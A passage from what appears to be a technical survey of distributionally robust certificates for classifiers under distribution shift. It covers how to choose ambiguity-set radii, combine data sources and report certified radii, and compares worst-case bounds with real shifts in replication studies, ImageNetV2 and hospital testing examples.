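An expert may instead know which part of the population will change. *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Papagoudis and Boskos, 2026) divides the inputs into regions and gives each region its own transport budget. In the earlier 1%/4%/95% example, suppose the 4% at a distance of 0.5 from failure are night photographs and the 95% at a distance of 2 are daytime ones. A single $W_1$ budget of 0.1 gives a worst-case failure probability of 9%. If the engineer assigns 0.09 of that budget to the night photographs and 0.01 to the daytime ones, the adversary can still make all the night photographs fail, but can add daytime failures amounting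 to only 0.5% of the population. The worst case is then 5.5%. This improvement depends entirely on the engineer being right that daytime photographs will hardly change.

### Measuring the distance from deployment data

Once a system is in use or in a trial, developers can collect unlabelled inputs and compare them with the original data. This seems the most direct way to get evidence about the radius, but for photographs the comparison is difficult with both Wasserstein distances and f-divergences.

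The Wasserstein distance between two samples can be large even when both come from the same distribution. In the earlier example of pure-noise images, nearly all new images are far from all 60,000 images in the sample. The measured $W_1$ distance to a deployment sample from the same distribution would therefore be at least 0.48, although the true distance is zero. Overestimating the distance is safe, but this estimate is far too large for a 5% limit. The error is smaller for real photographs, but not zero.

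With f-divergences the direct comparison fails completely, because two samples from a continuous distribution share no inputs. Developers can instead train a second classifier to tell deployment inputs from original ones. If it is right on a share $a$ of fresh inputs, half from each source, then

$$\text{total variation} \ge 2a - 1,$$

because the inputs it assigns to deployment form an event whose probability differs by $2a - 1$ between the two distributions. An accuracy of 52% shows a distance of at least 0.04, ignoring sampling error. But a certificate needs an upper bound, and a better classifier might have found a larger difference.

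No estimator can solve this problem in general. Suppose the original population consists of $10^{12}$ equally likely images and deployment uses a random half of them, so the total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.5. Samples of 10,000 images from each source almost never contain the same image twice, so they look like two samples from a single population. Any procedure that reported a distance well below 0.5 when nothing had changed would also do so here. A useful upper bound therefore needs assumptions about how the two distributions can differ.

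The radius is easy to estimate if the developer assumes that only the mix of a few groups changes. Suppose night scenes made up 5% of the original photographs and make up 1,000 of 10,000 in deployment. A 95% confidence interval for their new share then ends at about 10.6%. Within that interval, the chi-square divergence between the old and new mixes is at most 0.066, which the developer can use as the radius of a grouped ball. The ball is useful for later changes in the mix, which the measurement doesn't cover. For the measured mix, the developer hardly needs a ball, because reweighting the two groups' failure rates gives the new failure rate directly.

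Unlabelled data also cannot show whether the correct label for the same photograph has changed. The measurements arrive only after deployment begins, so they are better suited to monitoring an existing certificate than to approving a system before release.

### Tuning the radius on held-out performance

In machine learning, developers usually set a parameter by trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out data. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, study what this does to training with a divergence penalty. They choose the decision that maximises the worst-case expected reward, where the adversary pays $1/\delta$ per unit of divergence. A larger $\delta$ makes the adversary stronger. For KL and a small $\delta$, the objective is approximately

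$$\text{mean reward} - \frac{\delta}{2} \times \text{variance of the reward}.$$

A small $\delta$ moves the decision away from the one with the highest mean by an amount proportional to $\delta$. The mean is flat at its maximum, so with plenty of data it falls only in proportion to $\delta^2$, while the variance falls in proportion to $\delta$. Gotoh and colleagues conclude that developers should look at both the mean and the variance when they tune $\delta$, because most of the benefit is the lower variance.

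Their bootstrap procedure draws many new datasets with replacement from the original sample, solves the robust problem on each for a range of values of $\delta$, and evaluates every solution on the original sample. Averaging the results for each $\delta$ gives a curve of mean against variance, and the developer picks a point on it.

They tried this on a portfolio of ten industries, using 50 months of returns up to June 1972. The curve suggested a $\delta$ between 2 and 5. Maximising the mean alone gave a $\delta$ of zero, which means no robustness. A common recommendation is to use the KL ball that contains 95% of the bootstrapped distributions, which here corresponded to a $\delta$ of 31. Over three later periods of 50 months, portfolios from balls of this kind had low variance but a substantially lower mean utility.

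This is good evidence that the standard confidence levels can be too cautious for choosing a portfolio, but it doesn't show how large future shifts will be. The bootstrap datasets all come from the training sample, so the curve would have been the same even if the economy had changed completely in July 1972.

The method can't select a radius for a finished classifier, because the classifier's held-out failure rate is the same at every radius and only the bound changes. Developers could hold out data from another year or place, or estimate a radius from slices of the data as Cauchois and colleagues do, but the evidence then covers only future shifts that resemble the ones in the data.

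### Combining several data sources

A developer may have several datasets, each imperfect in a different way. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Şen, Selvi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small community hospital that adds the records of a large academic medical centre to its own. The medical centre has far more data, but its patients differ from the hospital's.

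Their method draws one ball around each dataset and requires the specification to hold only for distributions in all the balls. The type of ball can differ with the flaw in each dataset. A $W_\infty$ ball suits measurement noise with a known maximum, which becomes the radius. A total variation ball suits a dataset with outliers, and its radius is the share of outliers. A $W_2$ ball suits a dataset from a shifted population.

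The intersection can give a much lower worst case than any single ball. Suppose one source puts all its weight on the number 0, another puts all its weight on 2, and the loss at $x$ is $\lvert x - 1\rvert$. With a $W_1$ radius of 1.1, the worst-case risk over either ball alone is 2.1. For distributions in both balls, the inequality

$$\lvert x - 1 \rvert \le \tfrac{1}{2}\lvert x \rvert + \tfrac{1}{2}\lvert x - 2 \rvert$$

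splits the loss into two parts. The average of $\lvert x\rvert$ is at most 1.1 in one ball, and the average of $\lvert x - 2\rvert$ is at most 1.1 in the other, so the worst-case risk is at most $0.55 + 0.55 = 1.1$. A distribution with equal weight on $-0.1$ and 2.1 attains it.

The general method of Şen and colleagues uses the same idea. They split the loss among the balls and add up a separate worst case for each. Any valid split gives an upper bound, and they search only simple splits to keep the method fast. Exact methods for Wasserstein balls around samples have to consider every combination of one data point from each source, which means a billion combinations for three datasets of 1,000 records.

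Combining sources can also expose a radius that is too small. Suppose a classifier fails on 1% of the community hospital's patients and 10% of the medical centre's. With total variation radii of 0.02 and 0.03, the failure probability under the target distribution would have to be at most 3% and at least 7%. No distribution satisfies both, so at least one radius must be too small. A developer who overlooks this could be badly misled, because any bound on the failure probability holds trivially when no distribution lies in both balls. Checking whether the balls intersect is hard in general. For $W_2$ balls, it is NP-hard when the number of sources and the number of coordinates can both grow.

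Some of the radii can now be based on evidence, such as a measuring instrument's data sheet or an audit of mislabelled records. The radius for the medical centre's ball is still the distance between its patients and those the model will serve, and the method requires that distance as an input.

### Bounding how fast the loss grows

Robust satisficing avoids fixing a radius altogether. The developer names a tolerated loss $\tau$, and the method finds the smallest slope $k$ such that

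$$E_Q[\ell] \le \tau + k\, W_1(Q, P) \quad \text{for every distribution } Q.$$

Li, Xu and Zhan (2024), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*, argue that a radius is hard to translate into real-world values, whereas $\tau$ is an expected cost. They also show that if the loss has a Lipschitz constant, the slope never exceeds it.

For a finished model, the inequality holds for every $Q$ exactly when $E_P[\phi_k(Z)] \le \tau$, so each pair of $\tau$ and $k$ corresponds to one of the straight-line bounds that the Wasserstein dual gives for a fixed penalty $\gamma = k$. The 1%/4%/95% example gives these bounds on the failure probability.

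| Tolerated failure probability | Slope $k$ | Bound at $W_1 = 0.02$ | Bound at $W_1 = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 5% | 21% |
| 3% | 1 | 5% | 13% |
| 4% | 0.5 | 5% | 9% |

Tolerating a higher failure probability at the centre gives a bound that grows more slowly with distance. A reader can apply any row to a shift of any size, but needs to know the $W_1$ distance to compute the bound. The slope is a loss per unit of distance, so it is no easier to interpret than the radius.

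The method does affect which model training produces. The 2026 comparison by Li and colleagues bounds the extra loss in deployment when the true shift has $W_1$ size $d$ and the loss has Lipschitz constant $K$. With ordinary training, the shift contributes $Kd$ to the bound. Training against a ball of radius $r$ reduces this to $K(d - r)_+$ but adds a robustness penalty that grows with $r$. Robust satisficing reduces it to $kd$ but adds the increase in average training loss that the developer has accepted.

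If the developer knows the size of the shift but not its direction, the ball has the better bound. Setting $r = d$ removes its shift term, while robust satisficing keeps a shift term of $kd$ and gives up about as much for robustness. If the developer knows the direction but seriously underestimates the size, robust satisficing can have the better bound. Its shift term is no larger than the ball's when the assumed distance is at most a fraction $1 - k/K$ of the true distance. With $K = 1$ and $k = 0.4$, that fraction is 60%.

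A lower upper bound does not guarantee a lower loss, but the simulations mostly agree with the theory. In one, ten shops order stock before demand rises by an unknown amount. When the assumed rise was far too small, robust satisficing had lower total costs than training against a ball. Training against a ball led to heavy overstocking and did worse than ordinary training when advance orders were cheap and the assumed rise was too large. In another simulation, with two products and shifts of a known size in 500 random directions, robust satisficing did worse overall than ordinary training. The choice between the two robust methods depends on what the developer already knows about the shift.

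### Reporting the largest radius at which the limit holds

Instead of choosing a radius and computing a bound, a developer can start from the limit and report the largest radius at which it holds. Gotoh and colleagues describe a similar rule for decisions, due to Brown, De Giorgi and Sim, which selects the largest robustness parameter that still meets a target in the worst case. For failure probabilities over a divergence ball, the developer sets $q$ equal to the limit and solves for $r$. With $p = 1\%$ and a limit of 5%, the KL radius is

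$$0.05 \log\frac{0.05}{0.01} + 0.95\log\frac{0.95}{0.99} \approx 0.080 - 0.039 = 0.041.$$

The next table gives the results for the other distances and for subpopulations. For scale, the last column shows how many standard deviations the mean of a single normally distributed measurement can move before the shifted distribution leaves the ball.

| Distance | Largest radius | Largest move of a normal mean |
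|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| KL | 0.041 | 0.29 |
| Hellinger, $H$ | 0.089 | 0.25 |
| Chi-square | about 0.16 | 0.39 |
| Subpopulation share | 20% | none |

Total variation is the easiest to explain. The limit holds as long as new or altered inputs replace at most 4% of the original ones, whatever the new inputs look like. The certificate therefore applies if 2% of photographs come from a new camera, but not if 10% do.

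A regulator would probably find the subpopulation share just as clear, since it means that no group making up at least a fifth of the population has a failure rate above 5%. This is the certificate $\alpha^*$ for realised errors. But regulators often care about smaller groups, and for a group of 10% the bound on the same classifier's failure rate is 10%. The share also doesn't cover gradual drift. If a normally distributed measurement shifts even slightly, some values become arbitrarily more common, and the new distribution is not a subpopulation of any size.

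The other three numbers are harder to interpret. A chi-square radius of 0.16 means that the weights of the inputs vary with a standard deviation of up to 0.4 around their average of 1. For a shift with a KL divergence of 0.041, someone who knew both distributions would need about 70 deployment inputs, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 that the shift had occurred. The Hellinger radius has no comparably simple interpretation. The table of normal means helps engineers who work with a few measurements, but the shift allowed in each mean shrinks quickly as the number of measurements grows. If 100 independent measurements all drift, a KL radius of 0.041 allows each mean to move by only 0.03 standard deviations.

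A regulator who asks for this kind of report has to name the distance, because this classifier would meet a required radius of at least 0.1 under chi-square but not under total variation, KL or Hellinger. The report should also allow for sampling error. If the 1% comes from 100 failures in 10,000 tests, the 95% upper bound on $p$ is 1.18%, and the radii fall to 0.038 in total variation, 0.035 in KL and about 0.125 in chi-square.

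A more basic objection to the numbers in the table is that, like the divergence certificates for the 0-1 loss, they only restate the failure rate, so publishing them adds no information about the classifier. A Wasserstein radius does add information. In the 1%/4%/95% example, the 5% limit holds up to a $W_1$ radius of 0.02. For the sturdier classifier with the same failure rate, whose other inputs all lie at a distance of 2 from failure, the limit holds up to 0.08.

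Reporting the largest radius guarantees a useful bound, because the bound equals the limit, and total variation or a subpopulation share gives the radius a unit that people can judge. But it provides no evidence that deployment will stay within that radius, which leaves most of the problem to the reader. That may be sensible when the reader knows more about the deployment than the developer does, as a fleet operator might about its own routes. A regulator who approves a system for general use lacks that knowledge, and could reasonably require the developer to list specific past changes, such as a new camera or a new city, and to give the distance of each from the original data in the same unit as the radius.

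## Whether real shifts fit inside useful balls

Researchers can measure past shifts and compare them with the radii at which a bound is still useful. The evidence so far suggests that a ball large enough to contain real shifts usually gives a much weaker bound than those shifts justify, because it also contains shifts of the same size that are far more harmful.

### Shifts between sites that ran the same experiment

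The most direct evidence comes from psychology. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, analysed two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same experiments. The Pipeline project tested 10 hypotheses about moral judgment. Many Labs 1 repeated well-known findings, such as the effect of describing a choice in terms of gains or losses. Together the two projects cover 680 studies, 65 sites and 25 hypotheses.

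For each pair of sites, Jin and colleagues used all the data from the first site, but only the participants' recorded characteristics from the second, such as age, gender and political ideology. They aimed for an interval that contains the second site's estimated effect 95% of the time. This is difficult because the sites can differ in their mix of participants (covariate shift) and in how participants with the same recorded characteristics respond (conditional shift).

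Intervals that assumed no shift contained the second site's estimate less than 95% of the time. Reweighting the first site's participants to resemble those at the second did not fix this, and sometimes made coverage worse because it understated the remaining uncertainty. This agrees with earlier work by Lu and colleagues on welfare-to-work programmes, where differences in participants' characteristics explained less than 10% of the discrepancies between sites.

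Jin and colleagues then allowed for conditional shift with a KL ball centred on the first site's distribution, reweighted to the second site's mix of participants. To find a radius, they trained classifiers to tell the two sites apart, once with the outcomes and once without. Dividing the two estimated likelihood ratios leaves the part due to conditional shift, which gives an estimate of $KL(Q \Vert P)$, where $Q$ is the second site's distribution and $P$ is the centre. (The paper's main text reverses the arguments, but the appendix describing the computation uses this order.) The radius for each hypothesis was the 99th percentile of these estimates over all pairs of sites, and the interval ran from the smallest to the largest effect over the ball.

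These worst-case intervals reached the target coverage, but they were much wider than intervals from a method that uses the covariate shift to predict the size of the conditional shift. That method compares the averages of $L$ recorded characteristics $X_1, \dots, X_L$ at the two sites:

$$t_X = \sqrt{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \left(\frac{E_Q[X_l] - E_P[X_l]}{\operatorname{sd}_P(X_l)}\right)^2}.$$

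In this formula, $P$ is the first site's distribution before reweighting. The method assumes that the conditional shift, also measured in standard deviations, is at most $t_X$. If the characteristics typically differ by 0.1 standard deviations, and the part of the outcome they cannot explain has a standard deviation of 2, the interval is the reweighted estimate plus or minus 0.2. Such intervals reached 95% coverage for most hypotheses.

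The comparison is somewhat unfair to both methods. Part of the worst-case interval's extra width comes from how the researchers chose the ball's radius. They used a single radius large enough for 99% of the pairs, while the other interval adapts to each pair. But they chose that radius using the second site's outcomes, which would be unavailable in practice, and they ignored the error in the estimated divergences. They note that a rigorous version would be wider still. The worst-case intervals were again much wider when they took the radius from other hypotheses at the same sites, which a researcher could do in practice.

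The choice of units also affects which kind of shift looks larger. Without dividing by standard deviations, conditional shift usually contributes more to the difference in effects, because the recorded characteristics explain little of the outcome. After the division, covariate shift is usually larger. Both statements are correct, but the first matters more to a developer who plans to certify against covariate shift alone, because the certificate would not cover most of the change.

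### Why the ball is pessimistic

A ball contains shifts in every direction up to a given size, and most real shifts do not point in the worst direction. To explain their results, Jin and colleagues formalize this idea with a model that divides the population into many equally likely pieces and multiplies each piece's weight by an independent random factor. The model represents a shift caused by many small accidental differences, such as the time of year or how a laboratory recruits participants.

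Suppose there are 10,000 pieces, the factors have mean 1 and variance 0.1, and a classifier fails on 100 of the pieces, so $p = 1\%$. The shifted distribution has a chi-square divergence of about 0.1 from the centre. Its failure probability is 1% times the average factor over the 100 failing pieces. This average typically differs from 1 by about $\sqrt{0.1/100} \approx 3\%$, so the shift typically changes the failure probability by about 0.03 percentage points. The worst-case failure probability over the chi-square ball of radius 0.1 is 4.1%, an increase about a hundred times as large as the typical change. An adversary reaches it by multiplying the weight of all 100 failing pieces by 4.1, and independent factors are almost never that large on all the failing pieces at once.

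The gap widens with the number of pieces $M$, because the typical change is smaller than the worst one by a factor of $\sqrt{M}$. A larger radius doesn't correct for this, since it increases both.

The model also explains why covariate shift can predict conditional shift. Random factors move the average of every quantity by a similar number of standard deviations, so shifts in the recorded characteristics indicate roughly how far the unrecorded ones have moved. But the model alone does not justify 95% intervals. With many uncorrelated characteristics, $t_X$ settles near the standard deviation of a typical shift, and the conditional shift is a single normal draw whose standard deviation may be just as large. It would then fall within $t_X$ of zero only 68% of the time. Randomly assigning participants to treatments raises this figure, because it adds variation to the outcomes that does not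 change between sites. The size of the increase has to be measured, and the two projects provide the evidence.

Jin and colleagues limit their conclusions to settings like these, in which experimenters try to keep everything the same. Their counterexample is a pair of studies, one that recruits university students and one that recruits middle-aged people. Moving a driving system from one city to another seems closer to the counterexample. A person who chooses inputs to make a system fail is the adversary that the ball describes.

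### Natural shifts in image recognition

Even a careful attempt to avoid a shift in image data can produce one too large for some balls to contain. Recht and colleagues built ImageNetV2 by repeating the process used to create the ImageNet test set. Ordinary prediction sets intended to miss the correct label 10% of the time missed it 20% of the time on ImageNetV2, so the ImageNet and ImageNetV2 distributions are at least 0.10 apart in total variation. At that radius, every classifier has a worst-case failure probability of at least 10%.

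A Wasserstein ball built on small pixel changes does not fit this shift either, since a new photograph of a different dog differs from every old photograph in most of its pixels. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested whether training a network to withstand small artificial changes also helps it cope with new photographs, using 204 ImageNet models and 213 test conditions. The artificial changes included noise, blur, simulated fog and adversarial perturbations. The natural shifts used unmodified images from new test sets and neighbouring video frames.

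Models that are more accurate on the standard test set tend to be more accurate under a shift too, so the researchers first fitted a curve that predicts the second accuracy from the first. They call the amount by which a model's accuracy under the shift exceeds this prediction its *effective robustness*. If models with 80% standard accuracy usually score 68% on new images, a model that scores 80% on the standard test set and 71% on the new images has an effective robustness of 3 percentage points.

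Robustness to artificial shifts often transferred little or not at all to natural ones. On ImageNetV2, standard accuracy predicted the accuracy of ordinary models almost perfectly, and most robustness techniques did not raise accuracy above that prediction. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data. Among the more accurate models, this added 1 to 2 percentage points in the best cases, though one network trained on 300 million images gained nothing.

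Adversarially trained networks did better on neighbouring video frames. These frames differ only slightly, so they are closest to the changes the networks had trained on. The networks' accuracy was on average 6.7 points above the curve on one video dataset and 4.9 points on another. But adversarial training also lowered their standard accuracy. Under the same shifts, adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, a common architecture, were on average 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate than the ordinary version.

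This is evidence against treating a certificate for small pixel changes as a sign of reliability on new photographs. It also partly supports divergence balls, which Hu and colleagues showed rank classifiers by their ordinary error. For a shift like ImageNetV2, that ranking was almost exactly right.

The results describe models from 2020. Developers have since trained on much larger and more varied datasets, the one approach that helped in several of these tests. CLIP, which was pretrained on a very large dataset, also kept more of its accuracy in the satellite-image comparison by Li and colleagues. The size of the gap in 2020 is therefore a poor guide to current models, although the distinction between artificial and natural shifts still matters.

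### Sets that allow only some kinds of change

A developer who knows what kind of change to expect can replace the ball with a narrower set. The simplest assumption is that the frequencies of the inputs change but the relation between inputs and labels stays fixed. As with subpopulations defined by chosen variables, the adversary can then use only the average loss $\mu(X)$ at each input $X$, so the variance of $\mu(X)$ replaces the variance of the loss in the chi-square formula.

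How much this helps depends on where the errors come from. Suppose a model predicts whether patients will return to hospital, and chance gives it a 10% probability of being wrong whatever a patient's record shows. The variance of $\mu(X)$ is then zero, so no change in the mix of patients can raise the error rate above 10%, whereas the worst case over the full chi-square ball of radius 0.1 is 19.5%. But if a photograph determines its label, a fixed classifier is either always right or always wrong on that photograph. Then $\mu(X)$ equals the loss, and the assumption doesn't lower the worst-case error rate.

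A change in the inputs can also be broader than the one a reviewer has in mind. When Subbaswamy and colleagues let all the input features of a diagnostic model shift, the age distribution of the worst 60% of patients differed substantially from the original. The age distribution stayed the same when only the ordering of tests could shift.

The opposite assumption is that only the label frequencies change. A driving system in a new city may see more pedestrians and fewer cars, but both look the same as before. Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2020), in *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation*, train networks against a KL ball around the label frequencies alone. They motivate this with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which has an average error of about 24% but about 80% on some classes.

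For a finished classifier, this is the grouped ball of Hu and colleagues with the classes as the groups. If the classes' error rates had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a chi-square radius of 0.1 on the label frequencies would give a worst-case error of 29%, compared with 38% for the full ball. The developer can also leave out the radius, since no mix of labels can raise the error above that of the worst class. This bound of about 80% is high, but it covers every label shift. Such a set would also have avoided most of the looseness of the bound in Weber and colleagues' label-shift experiment. However, the set doesn't cover changes in the pedestrians' clothes or the light in the new city.

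### Changing a known mechanism by a limited amount

In *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022) let the developer name a mechanism and limit how much it can change. In their main example, half of the patients have a disease. Doctors order a laboratory test for 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones. A model diagnoses the disease with 75% accuracy, using the test result and whether a doctor ordered the test.

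The shift changes the probability $p$ that a doctor orders a test. It adds $\delta_0$ to the log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, for every patient and a further $\delta_1$ for sick patients. Everything else stays the same, including the share of sick patients and the distribution of results among those tested.

Thams and colleagues describe how a developer and a medical expert could narrow the set in three steps. With no limits on the two numbers, the worst-case accuracy is 16%, but this occurs in the absurd case where doctors test every healthy patient and no sick ones. Limiting $\delta_1$ to between $-1$ and 1 raises the worst case to 50%, but nobody is tested in that case, so the expert might reject it too. The third set changes testing equally for everyone, with $\delta_1 = 0$ and $\delta_0$ between $-1.05$ and 1.05, so the overall testing rate can fall by at most 20 percentage points. This raises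 the worst-case accuracy to 69%.

The next table compares these sets with the smallest KL balls around the original population that contain them. The testing rates determine the radii, because nothing else changes.

| Permitted change in testing | Worst-case accuracy | Smallest KL radius that contains the set | Worst-case accuracy over that ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change for sick and for healthy patients | 16% | 1.31 | 1% |
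| Any overall change, limited extra change for the sick | 50% | 0.81 | 14% |
| The same limited change for everyone | 69% | 0.10 | 54% |

The structure of the set makes a large difference in every row. In the last row, the model loses 6 percentage points of accuracy under the worst change in testing, but 21 points under the worst distribution in a ball just large enough to contain that change. Naming a mechanism without limiting how much it changes can still give a weaker bound than a small ball does. The bound in the first row is 16%, compared with 54% for the smallest ball.

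Setting a minimum subpopulation share gives less control over the result. Thams and colleagues applied the method of Subbaswamy and colleagues to the same example and found that, for any share below 27%, the worst subpopulation is again one where all healthy patients and no sick patients get tested.

Their second example has many more parameters. A generative network produced pictures of faces from attributes such as age, baldness and lipstick, and a classifier predicted the person's gender. The shift could change 31 log-odds, as long as the square root of the sum of the squared changes was at most 2. That limit allows a single probability to rise from 50% to 88%, or all 31 log-odds to change by 0.36 each. The shifts the method found lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average. In a typical one, the share of older women who are bald rose from 5% to 11%, among other changes. The researchers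 also drew 400 random shifts of the same size, and all of them did less harm than this one, so even within a narrow set, a typical shift is milder than the worst. With a limit of 8 instead of 2, the average drop was 23 percentage points.

These figures are estimates, not certificates. The method approximates the loss by a quadratic function of the parameters and maximizes it, which takes about a hundredth of a second. For the faces, it predicted an accuracy of 86.3% under the shifts it found, while the true accuracy was 87.4%. In a simulation with a nonlinear relation between the variables, it underestimated the loss. The method also requires data on the attributes that change, and it cannot represent a change in how faces with the same attributes look.

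### When the assumed structure is wrong

Thams and colleagues warn that the worst-case loss can be too optimistic if the specified shifts leave out important real changes. This can happen in their hospital example. Suppose doctors at a new hospital test only 50% of sick patients instead of 73%, but still test 27% of healthy ones. The model's accuracy falls to 64%, below the 69% that the third set appeared to guarantee. That set does not contain this shift because it assumes testing changes equally for everyone.

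The KL ball of radius 0.10 does contain this shift, because the divergence is only 0.06, so the guarantee of 54% still holds. The best argument for the full ball is that it needs no model of how the shift arises and covers combinations of changes that nobody thought to list. A developer who assumes the wrong mechanism cannot detect the error from the narrower bound, and reweighting data from the original hospital cannot reveal that doctors elsewhere behave differently.

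However, the guarantee covers only shifts that are small in the chosen distance. Suppose the hospital buys new equipment that reports every result one standard deviation lower. The model's accuracy falls only to 71%, but the KL divergence is 0.25, so the shift is outside the ball and the guarantee doesn't apply. If the radius were large enough to include this shift, the guaranteed accuracy would be only about 40%.
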